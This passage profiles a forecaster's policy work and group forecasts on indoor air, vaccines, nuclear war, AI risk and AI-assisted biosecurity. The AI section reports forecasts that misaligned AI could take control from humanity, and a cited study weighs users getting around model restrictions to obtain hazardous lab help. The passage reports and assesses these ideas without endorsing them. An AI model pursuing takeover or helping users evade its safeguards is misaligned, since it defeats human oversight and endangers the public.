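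Stapp, Cambeiro and Lampert proposed a voluntary certificate for far-UVC lamps that achieve the equivalent of at least 12 air changes an hour within exposure limits. They also asked the EPA not to let carbon dioxide be the only measure of air quality in building codes, because the lamps kill microbes without removing the gas. They wanted more safety research and trials that measure infections in isolated groups, such as the crew of a naval ship.

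Researchers still need such trials. *A New UV Light May Help Stop Future Pandemics*, from April 2025, reports that the CDC considered far-UVC promising but wanted more evidence that it is safe and effective. Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* describes a research plan that ends with cluster-randomised trials, in which researchers randomly choose whole groups of people to get the lamps.

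### Indoor air

Indoor air was Cambeiro's main research subject at IFP, which published its report *Indoor Air Quality Is the Next Great Public Health Challenge* in June 2023. His co-author was probably the construction writer Brian Potter, because a later article apparently by Potter, reposted on Bored Reading, mentions a recent piece on indoor air that its author wrote with Cambeiro.

The report compares infected air to the fires that once destroyed large parts of American cities. People accepted such fires as a fact of urban life until building codes required fire-resistant materials, fire escapes and alarms. The risk of dying in a fire has fallen by roughly 90% over the past century. The report argues that codes could reduce airborne disease in the same way, since it also spreads because of how people design and run buildings.

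US ventilation standards mostly come from ASHRAE, a society of heating and cooling engineers. Its main standards require that air contain no known contaminants at harmful levels and that at least 80% of occupants not be dissatisfied with it. In practice, dissatisfaction mostly means being too hot or cold, and nobody asks how often people catch colds. The standards also apply to a building's design, so a ventilation system can deteriorate for years without anyone checking it.

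The report covers three remedies. Ventilation replaces indoor air, filters trap particles, and ultraviolet light disables microbes. All three can be measured in air changes an hour or an equivalent. If air mixes perfectly and the source is gone, the share of contamination remaining after t hours at λ air changes an hour is e^(−λt). Removing 99.9% takes 207 minutes at two air changes an hour, typical of an office, and 69 minutes at six. Real rooms have stagnant corners, which is one reason to combine methods.

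To estimate the benefit, IFP relied on a UK analysis that attributed more than half of airborne infections to 5% of buildings by floor area. Improving poor ventilation to six air changes an hour would reduce the spread of disease in such buildings by 30–50%. Cutting half of all infections by that much would reduce the total by 15–25%, so IFP's overall figure of 17% is on the cautious side. IFP valued the 17% reduction at nearly $20 billion a year, although 17% of its $100 billion estimate for the cost of airborne infections is $17 billion. The savings would be five to six times the cost of the improvements, which implies a cost of roughly $3–4 billion. The report doesn't break that cost down.

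These numbers are good evidence for cleaner air as a way to prevent ordinary illness, but weaker evidence for the report's claim that it could prevent pandemics. If each case of a new virus infects three people, a 17% reduction only lowers that to about 2.5. Only a virus with an R0 below about 1.2 would die out. Stopping one that spreads faster would take much cleaner air in many more buildings, or other measures as well.

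IFP recommended at least five air changes an hour, or the equivalent, in crowded buildings such as airports and gyms, with inspections every three years. It also called for large trials of far-UVC light and for federal incentives for states and cities to apply the rules to existing buildings, which outnumber new ones by about 100 to 1.

Adoption could take a decade or more, because states update their building codes slowly and often remove expensive provisions. The model code for houses requires fire sprinklers, for example, but nearly every state deletes the requirement after lobbying by home builders. The report therefore considers optional appendices and rewards such as permission to build taller. But even the best-known voluntary green building certificate covers only about 20% of commercial floor space after more than 20 years.

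ASHRAE approved a standard for controlling infectious aerosols that same month, under pressure from the White House, according to Salon's *Poor air filtration in schools is driving absences and tanking productivity* (2023). The article appeared four days before IFP's report, so the report can't have caused the decision. The US still has no national standards for indoor air, according to Brown University's *The Clean Indoor Air Initiative*. Representative Paul Tonko also said at a congressional briefing in March 2026 that indoor air remained largely unregulated, as reported in HPAC Engineering's *Five Takeaways from a Congressional IAQ Briefing*.

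### DARPA and downside risk

DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked in 2023 how it should assess the ethical, legal and social effects of new technologies. IFP responded with a public comment, *How DARPA Can Anticipate Downside Risk* (2023). IFP submitted it as an institution, so Cambeiro's share of the writing is unclear, but the proposal draws directly on competitive forecasting.

IFP wanted DARPA to estimate how likely an adversary would be to misuse, steal or copy a technology, and how much damage would follow. A dedicated team or the agency's Tech Council could make the forecasts. Programme managers know their projects best, but might play down the risks of work they want to fund. DARPA could use the forecasts to develop defences before the weapons they are meant to stop.

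Forecasters would start with short-term questions that resolve while they are still in their jobs, so that DARPA could score them and learn whom to trust on longer-term risks. This is a sensible way to deal with how hard it is to score forecasts of rare disasters, but someone who predicts next year's technical milestones well may not be good at predicting misuse ten years later. IFP also suggested adding questions about theft and proliferation to the Heilmeier questions, the checklist DARPA uses to judge proposals.

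DARPA has since appointed the law professor Rebecca Crootof as a visiting scholar on these issues. The agency was already working on the subject when it asked for comments, and no source credits IFP with the appointment. IFP later made the same forecasting proposal to the health research agency ARPA-H in *Preventing the Misuse of Breakthrough Health Research*.

### Vaccines that reduce transmission

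Project NextGen was a $5 billion federal programme to develop better COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. BARDA, an agency that funds medical countermeasures, asked for comments on its list of desired vaccine features. IFP filed its reply in August 2023 and published it that November as *How Project NextGen Can Create Better Vaccines*.

BARDA's list set a 70% reduction in transmission as an ideal but had no minimum. IFP proposed a minimum of about 50%. Companies have too little reason to develop vaccines that prevent transmission, because the infections that vaccinated people pass on harm others rather than themselves. IFP also asked for protection against the wider group of coronaviruses that includes MERS, and favoured vaccines given through the nose, mouth or skin.

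A simple epidemic model supported the minimum. It assumed that 69.5% of people had been vaccinated, as in the US at the time, and that everyone mixed at random. A vaccine that halves transmission from vaccinated people would then cut overall transmission by about 35%, enough to stop a variant whose cases would otherwise infect up to 1.5 people each. If the vaccine cuts transmission from vaccinated people by 70%, the limit rises to 1.9.

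A strict 50% minimum could have excluded a vaccine much better than the existing ones. In the UK data IFP used, two doses reduced onward transmission of the Omicron variant outside the home by only about 15%.

Project NextGen later funded the $50 million Patch Forward Prize, described in Luminary Labs' *Accelerating new vaccine technologies*. According to ASPR's *Objective 2 Enhanced Protection Improved Vaccines*, its first competition aimed to bring skin-patch RNA vaccines into clinical testing. That aim matches IFP's preference for needle-free vaccines, but neither source links the prize to IFP or Cambeiro.

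## Group forecasts of nuclear war and AI, and advice on AI and biology

In 2022, Cambeiro contributed to two group forecasts outside his field, one on nuclear war and one on AI. Samotsvety organised both and published the pooled figures and the spread of opinion, but not his individual forecasts.

### How Samotsvety pools forecasts

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started the group as a team on CSET-Foretell, a forecasting site later renamed INFER. According to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, they won the site's first two seasons, with a relative score of −3.259 in 2021 against −0.889 for the runners-up (lower is better). They later recruited mostly from Good Judgment Open. Some members joined through social connections, which Lifland says tilted the group towards effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and takes a strong interest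 in risks of human extinction.

The group usually combines forecasts by dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p). Suppose forecasts of 0.1%, 1% and 10% remain. Their odds are 1/999, 1/99 and 1/9, which multiply to 1/890,109. The cube root is about 1/96, or a probability of 1.03%. A simple average would give 3.7%, with nine-tenths of that coming from the 10% forecast.

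This method suits rare events, where people's forecasts often differ by factors of ten. But a forecast very close to zero can lower the result a lot, so the result depends heavily on whether the group drops extreme forecasts.

### The risk of a nuclear strike on London

About two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Samotsvety (2022) estimated the risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in London within a month at 24 in a million. Cambeiro was one of the eight forecasters, five of whom were members of Samotsvety. The estimate excluded the extreme forecasts, and the rest ranged from 7 to 61 in a million. Pooling all eight forecasts, which ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5 in a million, lowered the estimate to 3.1 in a million.

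The group multiplied four numbers: the chance of a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia, the chance that it would reach London, the chance that well-informed people would fail to leave in time, and the share of people the explosion would kill. The estimate of 24 in a million therefore applies to someone who follows the news and is ready to leave. For someone who would stay whatever happened, the estimate is about 94 in a million, using the same numbers.

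For someone with 50 years left to live, a 24 in a million risk of death means losing about ten hours of life on average. The group thought the lost work and inconvenience of leaving would outweigh that, so it advised against evacuating London or other major cities.

J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear-policy researcher at the think tank New America, arrived at a risk about 15 times as high:

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
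|---|---|---|
| NATO and Russia have a nuclear exchange within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| If so, a nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% |
| If so, well-informed people fail to leave beforehand | 25% | 70% |
| Share of people in central London who die | 78% | 78% |
| Overall risk of death | 24 in a million | 370 in a million |

Different estimates of the chance of a strike on London and the chance of failing to escape it account for a factor of ten between the two results. Scoblic objected that an 18% chance of a strike implied an 82% chance that London would not be hit in a nuclear war already under way between NATO and Russia. Strategists have argued since the early Cold War about whether anyone could control such a war, and Russian doctrine includes political centres among its targets. Scoblic also expected crowds to try to leave London at once if nuclear weapons were falling elsewhere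 in Europe.

He also doubted the first step. The group had justified a low starting risk partly by citing "new de-escalation methods", but it linked to an article on the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which was set up in 1963. Several arms-control treaties had collapsed since the Cold War. Scoblic preferred to start with the chance of a conventional war between NATO and Russia, because history offers more comparable cases. He put the chance of such a war within a year at 5%, and the chance of it turning nuclear at 25%.

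Yagudin and Sempere replied that their readers would leave London at early warning signs, before any nuclear exchange. Scoblic agreed that such people would have a better chance of escaping, but he wondered how many would really leave and stay away for months. Yagudin and Sempere said this change alone would bring Scoblic's estimate within the range of the group's forecasts. By the published figures, it would still be about 130 in a million, slightly above the group's highest forecast.

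They also argued that a hard question doesn't require an answer near 50%. A war could stop after a single accident, stay within Ukraine, stay within Europe or spread further, so a person who knew nothing would give each outcome 25%. Scoblic answered that this depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Splitting containment into a dozen outcomes would make escalation look very unlikely. He was right, so the 18% has to rest on the group's other argument, that both sides would want to avoid losing their capitals. Scoblic thought each side would also fear losing its weapons on the ground and might strike first. Neither Scoblic nor the group had data to settle this, because nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other.

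In October, after further threats from Russia, Samotsvety (2022) gave a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year, and recommended leaving major cities if it did. The group named the seven people who provided forecasts, and Cambeiro was not one of them.

Their answers also show how rough such small probabilities are. Multiplying their probabilities for the separate steps gave a 0.02% chance of a nuclear strike on London within one to three months. Asked directly about October alone, the same people gave 0.066%. The shorter period should have had the lower probability, but its figure was about three times as high.

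### AI takeover and existential catastrophe

In September 2022, Lifland published forecasts from eleven members of Samotsvety, including Cambeiro. Some of the questions came from the FTX Foundation, a philanthropic funder, and concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI). The foundation defined AGI as AI that transforms the world about as much as cheap, complete substitutes for human labour would.

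| Question | All eleven | Five less involved in effective altruism | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI arrives within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

In a misaligned takeover, AI systems with goals that people did not intend take control from humanity. The 25% assumes that no other catastrophe happens before AI becomes advanced enough to attempt this. The 38% covers any existential catastrophe that AI causes, including through deliberate misuse, but assumes that AGI arrives by 2070. The group published no probability for AGI by 2070, but its forecasts for 2042 and 2100 imply one between 32% and 73%. The chance of AGI by 2070 followed by such a catastrophe would therefore be roughly 12–28%.

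Lifland calculated separate results for the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining, to reduce concerns about in-group bias. They thought AGI by 2100 was slightly more likely than the full group did, but gave much lower probabilities of disaster, so they disagreed with the others mainly about how dangerous AI would be. This is weak evidence, though, because each of their figures excludes the highest and lowest forecasts and so depends on only three people.

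Cambeiro's answers could lie anywhere in the ranges, and Lifland didn't say whether he was among the five. The individual forecasts behind the pooled 25% ranged from 3% to 91.5%, so the pooled figure is almost no guide to what any one forecaster answered.

Other skilled forecasters were far less worried. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 Superforecasters and 89 experts. Rose Hadshar and the institute reported that the median Superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 0.38% chance that it would cause human extinction. The AI experts gave 12% and 3%.

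In a survey after the tournament, Superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. Samotsvety's figure, based on nearly the same definition of AGI, was 38%. Part of the gap exists because Samotsvety's figure was for existential catastrophe, which could include an AI takeover that left most people alive.

Different definitions probably don't explain most of the disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 participants forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The concerned experts gave it a 20% chance, while the sceptical group, made up mainly of Superforecasters, gave it 0.12%. Cambeiro's title of Superforecaster doesn't indicate his own view, because several members of Samotsvety are also Superforecasters.

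The tournament's early results favour the experts over the Superforecasters on the speed of AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, Superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from experts.

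That is only a modest reason to distrust the Superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk. Someone can underestimate how quickly AI will improve and still be right that it won't cause a catastrophe. Across the 38 questions that had resolved, FRI found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risks.

### Later updates without Cambeiro

Cambeiro does not appear to have contributed to Samotsvety's later forecasts of AI. In January 2023, the group gave about a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 and 63% by 2050 (Samotsvety, 2023). Four months earlier, it had given a 32% chance by 2042. The January forecast used a different test for AGI, whether an AI could pass as a highly knowledgeable human under hostile questioning, but the group also said that members had thought more about the subject and spent time with new systems. Cambeiro was not among the ten people it thanked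 for forecasts or discussion.

He was also not among the seven forecasters who produced an October 2024 list of possible catastrophes. Samotsvety (2024) gave AI a 10% chance of causing more than a million deaths in a single year during the next decade, with individual forecasts ranging from 1% to 40%. It gave biological weapons a 2.2% chance, based on three forecasts. Cambeiro's 19% forecast of a pandemic killing more than 20 million people included four percentage points he had added for engineered pathogens. He seems to have been considerably more worried about them than these three forecasters were, though his figure was an adjustment rather than a separate forecast.

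### AI and biosecurity

The closest thing to a public position on AI from Cambeiro is *How AI Can Help Prevent Biosecurity Disasters* (2023), a comment listed on his author page at the Institute for Progress. The institute submitted it in response to a White House request for information on a national AI strategy. As with the DARPA comment, the institute filed it under its own name, so how much he contributed is unknown.

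IFP expected AI to detect outbreaks earlier by analysing genetic sequences, medical records and social media. AI could also help human forecasters anticipate new biological threats, flag dangerous orders at companies that make synthetic DNA, and speed up the design of vaccines and drugs. The comment gave little evidence for the size of these benefits. Its most concrete example was a drug candidate designed with AI that was about to enter the second phase of clinical trials.

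IFP described the risks using a distinction from the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can explain technical subjects and help solve laboratory problems, so they might let less skilled people attempt work that once required experts. Biological design tools, such as software for designing proteins, are more useful to people who already have expertise, and might let them create pathogens worse than any that exist now.

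IFP proposed that a team led or supported by the government test language models for dangerous biological capabilities before companies release them. For the few design tools with the highest risks, it proposed that the government consider controlled access, in which users prove their identity and document a safety review. Most scientific software would remain unrestricted, but IFP didn't explain in the comment how officials would decide which tools to control.

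Its evidence on language models was also thin. IFP cited a classroom exercise in which students used chatbots to gather sensitive information within an hour. The exercise had no comparison group using only search engines, so it couldn't show how much the chatbots helped. Finding information also doesn't show that a person could use it in a laboratory.

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters estimated the risk that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

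The study supports the case for safeguards, though not exactly those IFP had chosen. In a scenario where AI helped half of non-experts complete a hazardous laboratory task, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting around their models' restrictions and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The testing IFP wanted could show whether a model was able to give that much help, but someone would still have to act on the result.

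A written test may also be a poor guide to what people can do in a laboratory. In 2025, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic tasks in molecular biology, randomly assigning them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Parry, Williams and colleagues reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (2026) that 5.2% of the group with language models finished all three tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group. That is a difference of about one person, four compared with five, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

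Few forecasters had expected this result. The median prediction among 77 Superforecasters and experts was 27% with language models and 12% without. Superforecasters came closest, with 16% and 8%, while virologists predicted 40% and 30%. After seeing the results, respondents lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found that language models made novices five times as likely to succeed.

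The trial weakens IFP's claim about the language models of mid-2025, but newer models are more capable, and the trial did not test biological design tools. It also suggests that pre-release testing should include experiments with people working in laboratories, since o3's success on the virology test would have made the danger look greater than the trial did.

### AI as a forecaster

IFP had expected AI to assist human forecasters, but by 2026 AI was competing with them. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models had probably caught up with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment disagreed in *Not So Fast*, arguing that an AI that relies on market prices will move whenever the market does, even when the market is overreacting to news. It also said that Metaculus's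 professional forecasters had beaten AI in every quarterly contest "by a large margin".

That margin has nearly disappeared. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten Metaculus professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.
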